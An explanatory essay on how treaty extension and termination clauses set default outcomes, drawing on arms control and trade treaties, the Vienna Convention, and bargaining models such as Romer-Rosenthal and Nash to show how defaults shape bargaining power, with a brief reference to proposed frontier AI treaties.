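# Reversion points and veto power in treaty extension rules

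## What is a reversion point, and how does a treaty set one?

Most treaties contain a clause that sets how long the agreement lasts and how the parties can end it. Treaties differ widely in what happens when the parties do nothing. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, capped both countries' long-range nuclear weapons for ten years and allowed an extension of up to five more if both governments agreed. They extended it in 2021 and agreed on nothing further, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026).

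Russia's 1997 friendship treaty with Ukraine also had a ten-year term, but it renewed automatically in 2008. The treaty, including its promise that each country would respect the other's territory, was still in force four years after Russia annexed Crimea. It ended only after Ukraine's parliament passed a law in December 2018 to terminate it, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine-Russia friendship treaty expires*.

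The *reversion point* is the outcome if the parties reach no decision by the deadline. For New START it was the end of the treaty, and for the friendship treaty it was a further term. A *lapse rule* ends the agreement on a set date unless the required states renew it. A *continuation rule* keeps the agreement in force until someone takes a formal step to end or leave it. A *required consenter* is a state whose consent is necessary for a decision such as renewal. The reversion point matters in negotiations because it strengthens whichever side finds it more acceptable.

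The subject is topical again because researchers now propose treaties to limit the most advanced AI systems, for example by capping the computing power used to train them. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the mechanism for weakening or ending such an agreement has received little attention. A country ahead in AI may want a different default from a country behind. The closest evidence on what each default does comes from older agreements on trade, arms and sanctions.

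### The choices in a clause

Negotiators drafting a treaty's ending choose four things: what happens if nobody acts, whose consent is needed to change that, how often the question comes up, and what law or obligations remain after the treaty lapses. They mostly use dates, notices and votes, and rarely tie the ending to the treaty's purpose. None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed contains criteria that would end the whole treaty once met.

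Fixed terms are common in treaties. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012), a chapter on the law and practice of treaty exit, cites a random sample of 146 treaties, two-thirds of which had a finite duration. The share was nearly 80 percent for economic agreements and 44 percent for human rights agreements. *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos 2016) reports finite terms in over 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones.

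These figures overstate how common the lapse rule is, because a treaty with a finite term can either lapse or continue by default. Helfer notes that many bilateral agreements run for an initial term and then end unless the parties have "expressly or tacitly" extended them. If tacit extension is enough, the agreement has a continuation rule despite its fixed term. A public announcement of renewal does not settle which rule applies either. The friendship treaty that China and Russia signed in 2001 provides for automatic five-year extensions, according to *China, Russia Agree To Extend Good-Neighborliness Treaty For 5 Yrs* (Irfan, 2021). Yet the two governments announced in 2021 that they had agreed to extend it, and their presidents agreed to extend it again in May 2026, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with Russian President Vladimir Putin* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs,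 2026).

The number of required consenters varies just as widely. The USMCA is the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that replaced NAFTA in 2020. Under the lapse rule in its last chapter, *Final Provisions* (2023), the agreement ends after 16 years unless each party confirms in writing, through its head of government, that it wishes to continue. All three countries are therefore required consenters for renewal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, left the decision on its extension to a majority of its parties. An amendment, according to the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, requires a majority that includes every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then sitting on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A state can therefore have the power to block an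 amendment to a treaty without being able to block its extension.

The effect of a continuation rule depends on who can stop the agreement. Any one of the five powers in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships and aircraft carriers, could do so alone. By contrast, the *Agreement On Cooperation In The Area Of Environment And Rational Nature Use* renews for five years at a time "except when the Parties come to another decision." On that wording, the parties have to decide together to stop the renewal, so ending the agreement requires the consent of each one.

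Countries also bargain over how often they must decide whether to extend a treaty. The Trump administration reportedly wanted the new North American agreement to expire after five years unless all three countries chose to keep it, according to the trade law blog post *The U.S.-Mexico-Canada (AKA the New NAFTA) Trade Deal* (2018). The final text has the 16-year term, with a joint review on the sixth anniversary. Because that review falls ten years before the end date, the American refusal to confirm an extension on July 1, 2026 led only to yearly reviews, with the agreement in force until July 1, 2036, as White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) explains. In effect, the clause has two reversion points, yearly reviews in the near term and expiry in the long term.

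The Washington treaty had a fixed period followed by an open-ended one. No power could end it before December 31, 1936, but from then on any power could end it on two years' notice. All the powers had to hold a conference within a year of a notice, so they would be negotiating while the old limits still had at least a year to run.

| Clause | If nobody acts | Whose act changes that | When |
|---|---|---|---|
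| New START, Article XIV.2 | The treaty ends after ten years (with the extension, in February 2026) | Both parties together, for an extension of up to five years | Whenever either party raises the issue |
| NPT, Article X.2 | The clause names no outcome | A majority of the parties, choosing indefinite force or one or more fixed periods | At one conference, 25 years after entry into force |
| USMCA, Article 34.7 | The agreement ends after 16 years | All three parties, for a new 16-year term | At a review in year six, then every year if any party has not confirmed, or at any time between reviews |
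| Washington Naval Treaty, Article XXIII | The treaty continues past December 31, 1936 | Any one power, whose notice ends the treaty for all | On two years' notice, with the end of 1936 as the earliest end date |

The NPT is unusual among these treaties because Article X.2 gave the conference a choice between two ways of continuing the treaty but made no provision for a failure to choose. The parties chose indefinite force in May 1995, so they never had to determine what the reversion point was.

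### Ending a treaty and leaving it

Termination ends a treaty for all its parties, while withdrawal, which lawyers also call denunciation, ends it only for the party that leaves. In a treaty between two states, either party's withdrawal ends the treaty, but a larger treaty normally stays in force for the remaining parties. For instance, a country can leave the USMCA on six months' notice, and *Final Provisions* keeps the agreement in force for the other two. The USMCA also has a lapse rule, so a dissatisfied government can either wait for the agreement to lapse or withdraw.

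Under the Washington treaty, by contrast, one power's notice terminated the treaty "as regards all the Contracting Powers," so Japan's denunciation in December 1934, which Time reported, also released the United States and Britain. This difference is substantial for an agreement among rivals. When a treaty continues for the remaining states, they stay bound by its limits while the state that left is free of them, at least until they withdraw too. The Washington treaty could not legally leave any power in that position.

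Helfer sorts withdrawal clauses into five types: exit at any time, exit only after a fixed number of years, exit only at set intervals, exit on a particular occasion, and automatic exit when a state ratifies a later agreement. Most require notice, usually of six or twelve months, and few require a reason, with arms control treaties the main exception. A state leaving the NPT, for example, must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, with a statement of the "extraordinary events" it regards as having jeopardized its supreme interests. The leaving state generally judges for itself whether such events have occurred, so the requirement makes leaving somewhat harder diplomatically but adds little legal obstacle.

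### The general rules of treaty law

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) supplies background rules for making, interpreting and ending treaties, in addition to each treaty's own clauses. Three of its articles bear directly on the reversion point. The treaty archive of Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1980), has a version that contains them.

Article 54 allows a treaty to end, or a party to withdraw, either under the treaty's own provisions or at any time if all the parties consent after consulting any other contracting states. The default therefore matters only when the parties disagree. If they all agree, they can end the treaty before its term is up, whatever the clause provides, or conclude a new agreement to continue past an expiry date.

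Under Article 55, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because departures leave it with fewer parties than it needed to enter into force, but negotiators can choose a different rule. The Convention on the Political Rights of Women, one of Helfer's examples, ends if departures leave it with fewer than six parties.

Article 56 covers treaties that contain no provision on termination, denunciation or withdrawal. No party can leave such a treaty on its own unless the parties evidently intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Under either exception, the departing state must give at least twelve months' notice. The background rule of international law is therefore a strict continuation rule, because outside these exceptions release requires every party's consent. On this basis, Koremenos suggests that the many treaties with finite terms can count as deliberate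 departures from a default of indefinite duration.

The drafters themselves disagreed about what the "nature" of a treaty implies. Helfer traces the wording to two rapporteurs of the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the convention. Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed in 1957 that a treaty with no exit provision should last until all the parties agreed to end it, with exceptions for classes such as alliances and commercial treaties. Humphrey Waldock preferred to sort treaties into lists. A state could leave trade agreements, alliances and technical cooperation agreements, while boundary settlements, peace treaties and disarmament treaties would continue indefinitely. The commission could not agree on the lists, and Article 56 is the compromise.

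North Korea tested the rule in 1997 by trying to denounce the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no party could leave, partly because the covenant's rights belong to the people of each country and a change of government cannot remove them. The UN Secretary-General reached the same result under Article 54, which let North Korea leave only if all the other parties consented. At least one of them, Denmark, told him that it did not. In 2000 North Korea submitted its overdue report under the covenant. The committee's reasoning would be hard to apply to a treaty that limits weapons or technology, because such a treaty creates obligations between governments. Waldock's list supports treating disarmament treaties as permanent, but it never became law.

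It is also uncertain how widely these articles apply. The convention entered into force on January 27, 1980, well after the NPT and the Washington treaty, and the United States has signed but never ratified it. Its rules apply to older treaties and to states outside the convention only as far as they reflect customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of state practice. Helfer treats it as an open question whether the exit rules reflect customary law, but cites one commentator who holds that Article 56 has since become custom. A government that wants a predictable reversion point therefore has good reason to write one into the treaty.

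### What remains after a lapse

Some effects of a treaty outlast it, so "no agreement" does not return the parties to their position before the treaty. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, termination releases the parties from further performance but leaves intact the rights and obligations they have already acquired by carrying out the treaty. Article 43 adds that a state keeps any duty it has under international law independently of the treaty. Physical changes also last. For example, the end of the Washington treaty did not restore the warships that the five powers had scrapped under it.

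The parties can also agree that some terms will outlast the rest. Many investment treaties protect investments made before termination for a further ten, fifteen or twenty years. Most of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 was to run until the end of 1936, but Part IV, which set rules for submarine attacks on merchant ships, had no time limit. When the USMCA replaced NAFTA, the parties kept the old dispute panels for reviews of trade rulings that predated the new agreement.

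An older treaty may also fill the gap, as one partly did after START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons, expired in December 2009. New START did not enter into force until February 2011, and during those fourteen months a 2002 treaty remained in force. It required each side to have 2,200 warheads or fewer by the end of 2012, but it set no binding ceiling before that date and lacked START I's verification system. New START replaced the 2002 treaty, which would have expired at the end of 2012 anyway unless the parties extended it, and no earlier ceiling remained to fall back on in 2026. Negotiators who want to keep an older treaty as a fallback can try to suspend it instead of ending it when they conclude a new one on the same subject, as Article 59 of the Vienna Convention allows. The older treaty helps only if its own term has not expired in the meantime.

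Article VI of the NPT still required both countries to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race, but it sets no numerical limits. Russia proposed in September 2025 that both sides voluntarily observe New START's central limits for one more year, and the United States did not respond before the treaty expired, according to the Arms Control Association.

Trade agreements usually leave more obligations in place when they lapse. The three USMCA countries belong to the World Trade Organization, so if their agreement lapsed, they would still owe one another their WTO tariff commitments. Domestic law can also keep a treaty's terms in place for a time. If a legislature has written the terms into a statute, they remain domestic law until the legislature repeals them, unless the statute expires with the treaty.

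## How does the default give a state bargaining power?

The worse the reversion point is for a government, the worse the terms it will accept for renewing a treaty. Economists developed this theory while studying budget votes and trades between two people, and it applies to treaties with a few changes.

### A proposer, a voter and a fallback

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled a vote on public spending. An official proposes a budget, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback set by law, such as zero or the previous year's budget. The official wants the largest budget that can pass and knows what each voter would accept.

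Suppose there is only one voter, whose ideal budget is 5, while the official's is 10. The voter likes a budget less the further it is from 5 in either direction. With a fallback of 3, the official can propose 7 and win, because 3 and 7 are both 2 away from the voter's ideal. With a fallback of 0, the official can get 10, because both are 5 away. The voter would prefer 5 in either case, but the official doesn't propose it.

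The official's power depends on the fallback being lower than the voter wants. If the fallback is 5, no increase can pass. If it is 8, the voter would accept a cut, but the official has no reason to propose one, so spending stays at 8. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that, with many voters under majority rule, lowering a fallback that is already below the median voter's ideal never reduces the budget that passes and may increase it.

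Romer and Rosenthal used this result to criticize the "sunset" bills then before the US Congress, which were meant to eliminate outdated programs by requiring new authorization for federal programs at least every five years. Most legislators would not want funding for a program such as national defense to drop to zero, and an agency that controls the proposal can exploit that. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that a fallback above zero would better hold down spending on important programs.

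A lapse rule in a treaty can have the same effect. It looks like a safeguard for states that doubt the treaty, but it also gives leverage to any state that can present the others with final terms, if the others badly want the treaty to continue. Most treaty talks are less one-sided than this model, because every state whose consent is required can make a counterproposal.

### School budgets in Oregon

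Oregon offered a good test of the model because state law gave each school district its own fallback, the amount it could spend without a vote. This amount started from a base tied to the district's spending in 1916 and could grow by 6 percent a year. Fallbacks therefore varied widely, and many districts had a fallback of zero.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that held budget votes for the 1971–72 school year. They compared the budgets that officials proposed under different fallbacks, after adjusting for household income, the local tax cost of school spending and the number of students per family. They estimated a threshold of about $211 per student, which they interpret as the minimum needed to keep schools open. Officials whose fallback was just below the threshold proposed 14.3 percent more than those whose fallback was just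 above it. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4 to 25 percent. Some districts that failed to pass a budget closed their schools for several months, so the threat of closure was credible.

Above the threshold, the results fit the simple 1978 model less well. The model predicts that proposals fall as the fallback rises, but they rose slightly, by a little under 2 percent for every 10 percent increase in the fallback. An extension of the model with uncertain turnout allows either a rise or a fall. The Oregon figures are therefore better evidence that a disastrous fallback gives the proposer power than that every small change in the fallback matters.

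They also show how often both sides misjudged the situation. An official who knew exactly what voters would accept would have passed every budget on the first vote, by a narrow margin. Only 69 of the 111 districts passed their budget on the first vote, while 25 needed two votes, 13 needed three, and 4 needed four. Officials did not seem to learn much from losing. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 put the same budget to voters again and three proposed a slightly larger one.

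Voters acted as if state aid did not exist, although it averaged $229 per student and would have arrived even if they rejected the budget. They therefore overestimated the damage a rejection would do. If they had counted the aid, nearly every district would have been above the threshold. Officials' leverage came from the fallback that voters believed in, and a government that misjudges life without a treaty could likewise concede too much to renew it. This finding may not hold more widely. Ladha and colleagues found that each dollar of state aid added about a dollar to school spending. But in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, Stevens and Mason (1996) studied Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986 and found that large districts used the aid to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar.

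A district that spent heavily on schools in 1916 may also have valued them more in 1971, which makes comparisons between districts uncertain. Oregon later changed the rule itself. From 1987 through 1990, a "safety net" set each district's fallback at no less than the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The reform resembles a switch from a lapse rule to a continuation rule, and it is the closest thing in this literature to a direct test of the default's effect.

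### When both sides can make offers

The standard theory of bargaining between two sides with equal power to propose comes from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash assumed that two rational people know each other's preferences and are equally skilled at bargaining. He held that a reasonable outcome should leave no alternative that both would prefer, should treat the two equally if their positions are the same, and should not change if options they would not have chosen are removed.

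Only one outcome meets all these conditions. It is the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, with each gain measured from what that side gets if they do not cooperate. That starting point is the disagreement payoff. If the two can pay each other in money, the rule becomes simple: each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus, meaning whatever the agreement adds to the total. In symbols, if the agreement is worth S in total and the disagreement payoffs are d_A and d_B, then A ends up with

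d_A + (S − d_A − d_B) / 2.

If A's disagreement payoff rises by 1, A's share rises by 0.5. A gains just as much if B's disagreement payoff falls by 1. A state can therefore benefit from a default that would hurt it, as long as the default would hurt the other side more.

Later economists modeled the haggling itself, which Nash had left out. In their model, the two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces the prize to a fraction δ of its value. Suppose the prize starts at 1 and the side making the offer can keep x. The other side could refuse, make the next offer and keep x one round later, which is worth δx today. The first side therefore has to offer δx, which leaves it with x = 1 − δx, or x = 1/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9, the first side gets about 53% and the other about 47%. As the time between offers shrinks, the split approaches an even one, which is Nash's answer. If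 one side is more patient, it gets more.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that this process leads to Nash's solution whether the pressure to settle comes from impatience or from a risk that talks will collapse. The result depends on using the right disagreement payoff, and for treaties the choice of that payoff accounts for most of the difference between the two default rules.

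### When a threat to leave counts

A state's payoff when talks fail may depend on how they fail. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) distinguish three possibilities: the talks drag on without result, an outside event ends them, or one side leaves to take its best alternative. The disagreement payoff is what each side gets while the talks drag on if delay is the main harm, or what each would get after a collapse if that is the main worry.

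A side's outside option, the alternative it could take by walking away, works differently. Under the outside option principle, it affects the bargain only if it is better than what that side would get by staying. The other side then has to match it but need not offer more.

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, uses a house sale to explain how a default gives bargaining power. The owner would sell for £50,000 or more and a buyer would pay up to £70,000, so two equally patient people would agree on £60,000. A firm offer of £59,000 from someone else would not change the price, because the buyer knows that the owner would not turn down £60,000 to take it. If the rival offer is £65,000, the buyer has to match it. Enjoying the house during the negotiations also raises the price, even if the owner never considers leaving the talks, because it makes waiting easier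 for her.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the principle on human bargainers in *An outside option experiment*. Economists had often treated outside options as disagreement payoffs, so that even a poor alternative would raise a bargainer's share. The results supported the newer theory, in which an alternative matters only if the bargainer would actually take it.

Under a lapse rule, each state's disagreement payoff is what it would get without the treaty, while under a continuation rule it is what the state gets under the existing terms. In that case, the payoff without the treaty is only an outside option, which affects the bargaining only if some state would actually leave.

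The principle depends on when a side can walk out. In the basic model, a side can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Binmore and colleagues contrast this with sales by telephone, where a seller can make an offer and hang up if the answer is no. In that setting, the threat to leave is credible in some equilibria (patterns of behavior in which neither side gains by changing only its own) but not in others. Treaty withdrawal is usually closer to the basic model, because the notice period gives the other parties time to improve their offer.

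Competition can weaken the principle too. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can bargain with either of two buyers. If one buyer values the item at 10 and the other at 4, the principle predicts a price of 5 when everyone is patient. They find equilibria with any price from 5 to 10, and some with wasteful delay. Extra assumptions about behavior, such as that the seller never approaches a buyer hoping the talks will fail, restore the predicted price. The principle is therefore a reasonable starting point for a treaty between two states, but less reliable when a state can bargain with several competing partners.

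### One treaty under both rules

In this invented example, two states, A and B, have a treaty that is about to reach the end of its term. Compared with having no treaty, A gains 1 from it and B gains 5. The states know each other's payoffs, are equally skilled at bargaining and can pay each other. Leaving is free and ends the treaty.

Under a lapse rule, A and B both get 0 if they fail to agree. Renewal is worth 6 in total, so each should end up with 3. A gets only 1 from the treaty itself, so B pays A 2.

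Under a continuation rule, the treaty continues if nobody acts, so A keeps its gain of 1 and B keeps its gain of 5. A could threaten to leave unless B pays, but A would lose its own gain by leaving. B therefore has no reason to believe the threat and pays nothing.

Now suppose that A loses 1 from the treaty while B still gains 5, for a total gain of 4. Under a lapse rule, each state should end up with 2, so B pays A 3, which covers A's loss of 1 and gives A its 2 of the surplus. Under a continuation rule, A's threat to leave is now credible because A would be better off outside the treaty. But B only has to make A as well off as it would be after leaving, which takes a payment of 1.

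If A loses 6, no payment can save the treaty, because B would pay at most 5 to keep it and A needs at least 6. The treaty ends under both rules, since A refuses to renew it under one and withdraws under the other.

In this example, the lapse rule favors A because A gains less from the treaty than B does. The state that gains more pays half the difference to the other, so if A gained 7 and B gained 5, A would pay B 1. A state's bargaining power depends on how much it needs the agreement, and a powerful state can need it more than a weak one. The lapse rule gives the less dependent state a share of the whole surplus, while free exit under a continuation rule protects it only from a loss.

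### When states cannot pay and leaving is costly

So far the default has changed how much B pays but not whether the treaty survives. With full information and easy payments, the two states keep a treaty that benefits them overall and end one that does not, whatever the default is. The default does affect whether the treaty survives if B cannot pay A, and if leaving would harm A, for example by damaging its reputation or its other talks with B.

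Suppose that the states cannot pay each other, and that A loses 1 if the treaty continues, 2 if it leaves and nothing if the treaty lapses. Under a lapse rule, A refuses renewal and the treaty ends. Under a continuation rule, A stays because leaving would mean losing 2 instead of 1, so the treaty survives.

| What A gets from the treaty (B gains 5) | Lapse rule, payments possible | Continuation rule, payments possible, free exit | Lapse rule, no payments | Continuation rule, no payments, exit costs A 2 |
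|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 1 | Survives; B pays 2 | Survives; B pays nothing | Survives | Survives |
| Loses 1 | Survives; B pays 3 | Survives; B pays 1 | Ends | Survives |
| Loses 6 | Ends | Ends | Ends | Ends |

The default decides whether the treaty survives only if A would lose less by staying than by leaving. A state that lost 3 by staying would leave anyway. The treaty can also survive when the two states would do better overall without it. Under the continuation rule, this would happen if B gained only 0.5 and A lost 1.

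Both conditions are necessary. Suppose A loses 6 from the treaty and leaving alone costs it 2, but the states can pay each other. The treaty is worth −1 in total, so they have a reason to end it by agreement, which Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows at any time. A would pay B up to 2 for its consent, the same amount it would lose by leaving alone. The exit cost brings B money but does not keep the treaty in force.

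How hard a treaty is to leave also affects which clause the states choose. Meyer (2010) argues that a state that expects to become more powerful gives up an opportunity when it accepts a treaty that is hard to leave. Before joining, such a state will often ask for a larger share of the benefits, or for easier exit through a withdrawal or sunset clause. If he is right, the clause in a finished treaty partly reflects the parties' bargaining power when they signed it. A simple comparison of treaties with and without a lapse rule would then mix the effect of the clause with the effect of that power.

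### Can states really pay each other?

Governments rarely pay each other to sign treaties, but they can offer aid, tariff cuts or concessions in other talks. These are imperfect substitutes for money because the giver may lose more than the receiver gains, and because they are hard to divide into small amounts. Nash's barter example shows bargaining without money. Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, and gains 12 on his own scale while Jack gains 5 on his. The two scales cannot be compared, and there is no money to even out the result. Most treaty bargaining probably falls between this case and the one with easy payments, so a default is likely to affect both what states give up for an agreement and whether the agreement survives.

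Payments can also make the default matter less if no state has a veto. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a legislature in which one person makes all the proposals before a deadline and can adapt each one to the result of the last vote. If the proposals can include payments, the proposer gets their favorite outcome whatever the original default was. Under simple majority rule, three rounds are enough. The proposer can always find a change that some majority prefers to the current default, and a few such changes lead to the proposer's favorite outcome even though the voters foresee it.

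The result does not hold if any voter has a veto, because that voter can reject anything worse for it than the default. Every state whose consent is required to renew a treaty has such a veto. The default should therefore matter greatly for the USMCA, where all three countries must confirm an extension. It could have mattered less for the NPT's extension, which needed only a majority, if a single state had controlled the proposals.

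### What if the states do not know each other's payoffs?

In Oregon, 42 districts needed more than one vote partly because officials misjudged the voters. A government can misjudge another government in the same way, and the other government also has a reason to mislead it. Under a lapse rule, A gets more money the less it seems to gain from the treaty, so it will be tempted to complain about the treaty. Muthoo notes that hidden information can prevent deals that would benefit both sides, and that a harmful delay can be the only way for one side to prove that its complaint is genuine.

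Suppose now that A in the treaty example is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 3 from renewal, while B still gains 5. B cannot tell which is true of A, and it can make one final offer of payment. Under a lapse rule, B can offer 3, which guarantees renewal and leaves it with 2. If it offers nothing, it has an even chance of gaining the full 5, for an average of 2.5. B therefore does better on average by offering nothing, but the treaty then ends half the time, even though renewal would have given the two states a combined gain of 2.

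Under a continuation rule with an exit cost of 2, B needs to offer only 1 to keep a state that loses 3 under the treaty, since that state would lose 2 by leaving. The offer guarantees B 4, so B makes it and the treaty survives. With free exit, B would face the same choice as under the lapse rule, unless it could make a better offer during the notice period. In this case, the exit cost protects the treaty against B's bad guesses, and a continuation rule without one does little to protect it.

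### Can a state refuse a treaty that benefits it?

The payment of 2 in the first version of the example depends on A being willing to let the treaty lapse, even though A gains 1 from the treaty. This is the weakest part of the argument that the lapse rule gives a state bargaining power. If B makes a final offer of nothing just before the deadline, A loses 1 by refusing it. Binmore and colleagues, like the economist Thomas Schelling, doubt that anyone can often commit to such a refusal. In the models Binmore and colleagues use, the other side ignores a threat that would hurt the state making it.

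The outcome at the deadline then depends on which state makes the final offer. If A makes it, A can demand almost 5 from B, as the official in the budget model would. If B makes it, B can demand almost 1 from A. The payment of 2 is halfway between these outcomes, so it is what A would get on average if a coin toss decided who made the final offer. A should get more than 2 if the states expect A to make the final offer, and less if they expect B to make it.

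A's refusal is easier to believe if the states can sign a replacement treaty later. Refusing then means a delay, and each year without a treaty hurts B more than it hurts A. How much that helps A depends on the model. In the version where the states are equally patient, they still split the surplus evenly. In a version where each side loses a fixed amount per round, the side that loses less gets all or nearly all of the surplus.

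Governments can also make it harder for themselves to give in. Muthoo describes how they stir up public opinion before talks so that a concession would hurt them politically at home. The government that would be hurt more by backing down then has the stronger position, which may favor a weak government in a democracy over one that does not face voters. The tactic is dangerous when both sides use it, because they may commit themselves to incompatible demands. Such a deadlock ends a treaty that both governments wanted to keep if the treaty has a lapse rule, whereas under a continuation rule the treaty survives unless one of them withdraws. A government may have reason to accept losing the treaty if it expects to bargain with the same partner again.

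## What changes when the parties know they will bargain again?

In the examples so far, the states made a single decision and the fallback came from outside the talks. Many treaties instead have a continuation rule, under which the terms that states agree on today become the fallback the next time anyone wants to change them. Economists call such a fallback an *endogenous status quo*. A state that makes a concession therefore accepts worse terms now and a weaker position in later talks. *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2018) shows that a better fallback also helps a player in larger groups that decide by unanimity.

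### Why a state may refuse terms it likes

Suppose two countries, A and B, share a fishery and can change its catch limit only by agreement. They cannot pay each other. The limit is now high. Fish are scarce this year, so A would gain 1 from a low limit and B would gain 3. Next year, the last in the example, there is an even chance that fish will still be scarce and both countries will want a low limit again. Otherwise the stock will recover, and with a low limit A would lose 4 while B would still gain 1.

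If an agreed limit stays in force until both countries change it, A will refuse the low limit this year. A would gain 1 now by accepting it, but if fish stocks recovered, B would veto the return to a high limit and A would lose 4. The chance of a recovery is one half, so A's expected loss is 2. Both countries therefore spend this year under a limit that neither wants. If the low limit expired after a year and the high one returned, A would accept it, and the two could agree on a low limit again next year if fish were still scarce. Compared with the continuation rule, A would be better off by 1 and B by 3.

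Dziuda and Loeper (2011) analyze this problem in general in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*. They use government spending as an example. In a recession, every party may want to spend more, but fiscal conservatives may still resist an increase because they expect their opponents to veto a cut when the economy recovers. In the model, two players choose between two policies, left and right, in every period. Their preferences shift from one period to the next, and the policy changes only if both agree. Each player accepts an unfavorable default only if the gain today outweighs a weaker position later.

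A player's bias depends on what it wants when the two disagree, since the default has no effect when they agree. A player who prefers right on average will still vote for left too often if left is its choice in most disputes. The bias also reinforces itself, because players who expect more disputes care more about the default and defend their preferred one harder, which causes more disputes. In one numerical example, Dziuda and Loeper calculate that two players who both prefer right on average, and whose preferences conflict 34 percent of the time, vote for opposite policies 77 percent of the time. If the players are patient enough and their preferences are far enough apart, they almost never agree on a change, even when both would benefit from one.

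Requiring more parties to consent strengthens the bias toward the default. More parties have to agree to any change, and each has more reason to protect the default because a later change will be harder to get. Under simple majority rule with fixed preferences along a left–right line, the bias disappears because the player in the middle can get the policy changed back at any time.

Rules that make a policy easier to change in one direction than the other can also backfire. In the US Congress, some budget rules let a simple majority cut the deficit but require 60 percent of the votes to increase it. Dziuda and Loeper argue that such a rule can hinder deficit reduction, because opponents of a cut know how hard it would be to reverse. By the same logic, a treaty that lets a few parties tighten a limit but requires all of them to loosen it could make states more reluctant to tighten it.

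Dziuda and Loeper's remedy is a fixed default, such as an automatic sunset clause that returns policy to the same point each time. Dziuda and Loeper (2010) find that when the model has a known last period, a fixed default makes the players better off overall under fairly mild conditions. The 2011 version adds that a moving default can do better if circumstances change and stay changed for a long time, though the advantage is small in their example. In that case, the terms the players last agreed on are likely to suit the new conditions.

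### Holding back to get more later

A state that wants much stricter terms can also have reason to refuse a modest improvement. *Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2016) extends Romer and Rosenthal's model of a proposer and a voter to two periods, with uncertainty about who will hold power in the second.

Suppose that policy is a point on a line, now at 3. The proposer wants −10, and the government with a veto wants 0. Today the proposer can get −3, because that is as far from 0 as the current policy is. In the next period, a government wanting −4 will hold the veto. If policy is then at −3, the new government will be almost satisfied and will accept nothing beyond −5. If the proposer asks only for 0 today, the new government will later accept −8. Asking for less today therefore leaves policy 3 points further from the proposer's goal now and 3 points closer later, which benefits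 the proposer if the later period is long or important enough.

The same calculation can lead an opponent of reform to concede some of it. Buisseret and Bernhardt give the example of Britain's Second Reform Act of 1867, in which a Conservative government extended the vote to part of the working class. One historian they cite argues that the Act postponed further reform for nearly twenty years. In 1969, by contrast, left-wing members of the Labour Party who wanted to abolish the House of Lords helped defeat a plan to reform it. Michael Foot, one of their leaders, feared that a reformed chamber would last longer.

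A proposer that expects the next veto holder to be hostile gains nothing by waiting and should take what it can get now. A state's forecasts about future governments can therefore lead it either to make a quick deal or to delay.

### When a lasting default helps

A moving default does less harm when preferences are stable and the main uncertainty is who will control the agenda. *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) models two parties that divide a fixed budget each period between a public good, which benefits both, and private transfers to each side. The paper compares discretionary and mandatory programs. A discretionary program gets nothing unless the parties agree on new funding, similar to a treaty with a lapse rule. A mandatory program, such as Medicare, keeps its funding until the parties agree to change it.

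Mandatory programs lead to more spending on the public good. Before the parties know which of them will hold power first, both also expect to do better under mandatory programs if they are patient, they value the public good about equally and power changes hands often.

Duffy and Kim (2023) tested the model in *Public good bargaining under mandatory and discretionary rules*. Each pair of players had 100 points per round. A player who received X private points while the public account held Y points earned X + θ ln Y, where θ measures how much that player values the public good. θ was 40 for one player and 25 for the other. One player made a proposal, and the other could accept or reject it.

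If the public account resets after each round, a proposer who can keep every point not spent on the public good does best by setting Y equal to its own θ, which is 40 or 25. The players' combined earnings would be highest at Y = 65, the sum of their θ values, but the proposer ignores the other player's benefit.

When the public account carries over, today's proposer also thinks about the rounds in which the other player will propose. In those rounds the rival will have to fund the public good out of points it could otherwise keep. If δ is the chance that the game continues and p is the chance that the proposer keeps its role, the lasting level that suits the high-value player best is

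θ(1 + δ − 2δp) / (1 − δp).

The formula divides θ by the share of the future in which the player expects to be proposer, with each period weighted by the chance that the game lasts that long. In the experiment δ was 0.8 and p was 0.6, so the share was 62 percent and the formula gives 64.6, almost exactly the efficient amount. A proposer that expects to lose power sooner will lock in more spending.

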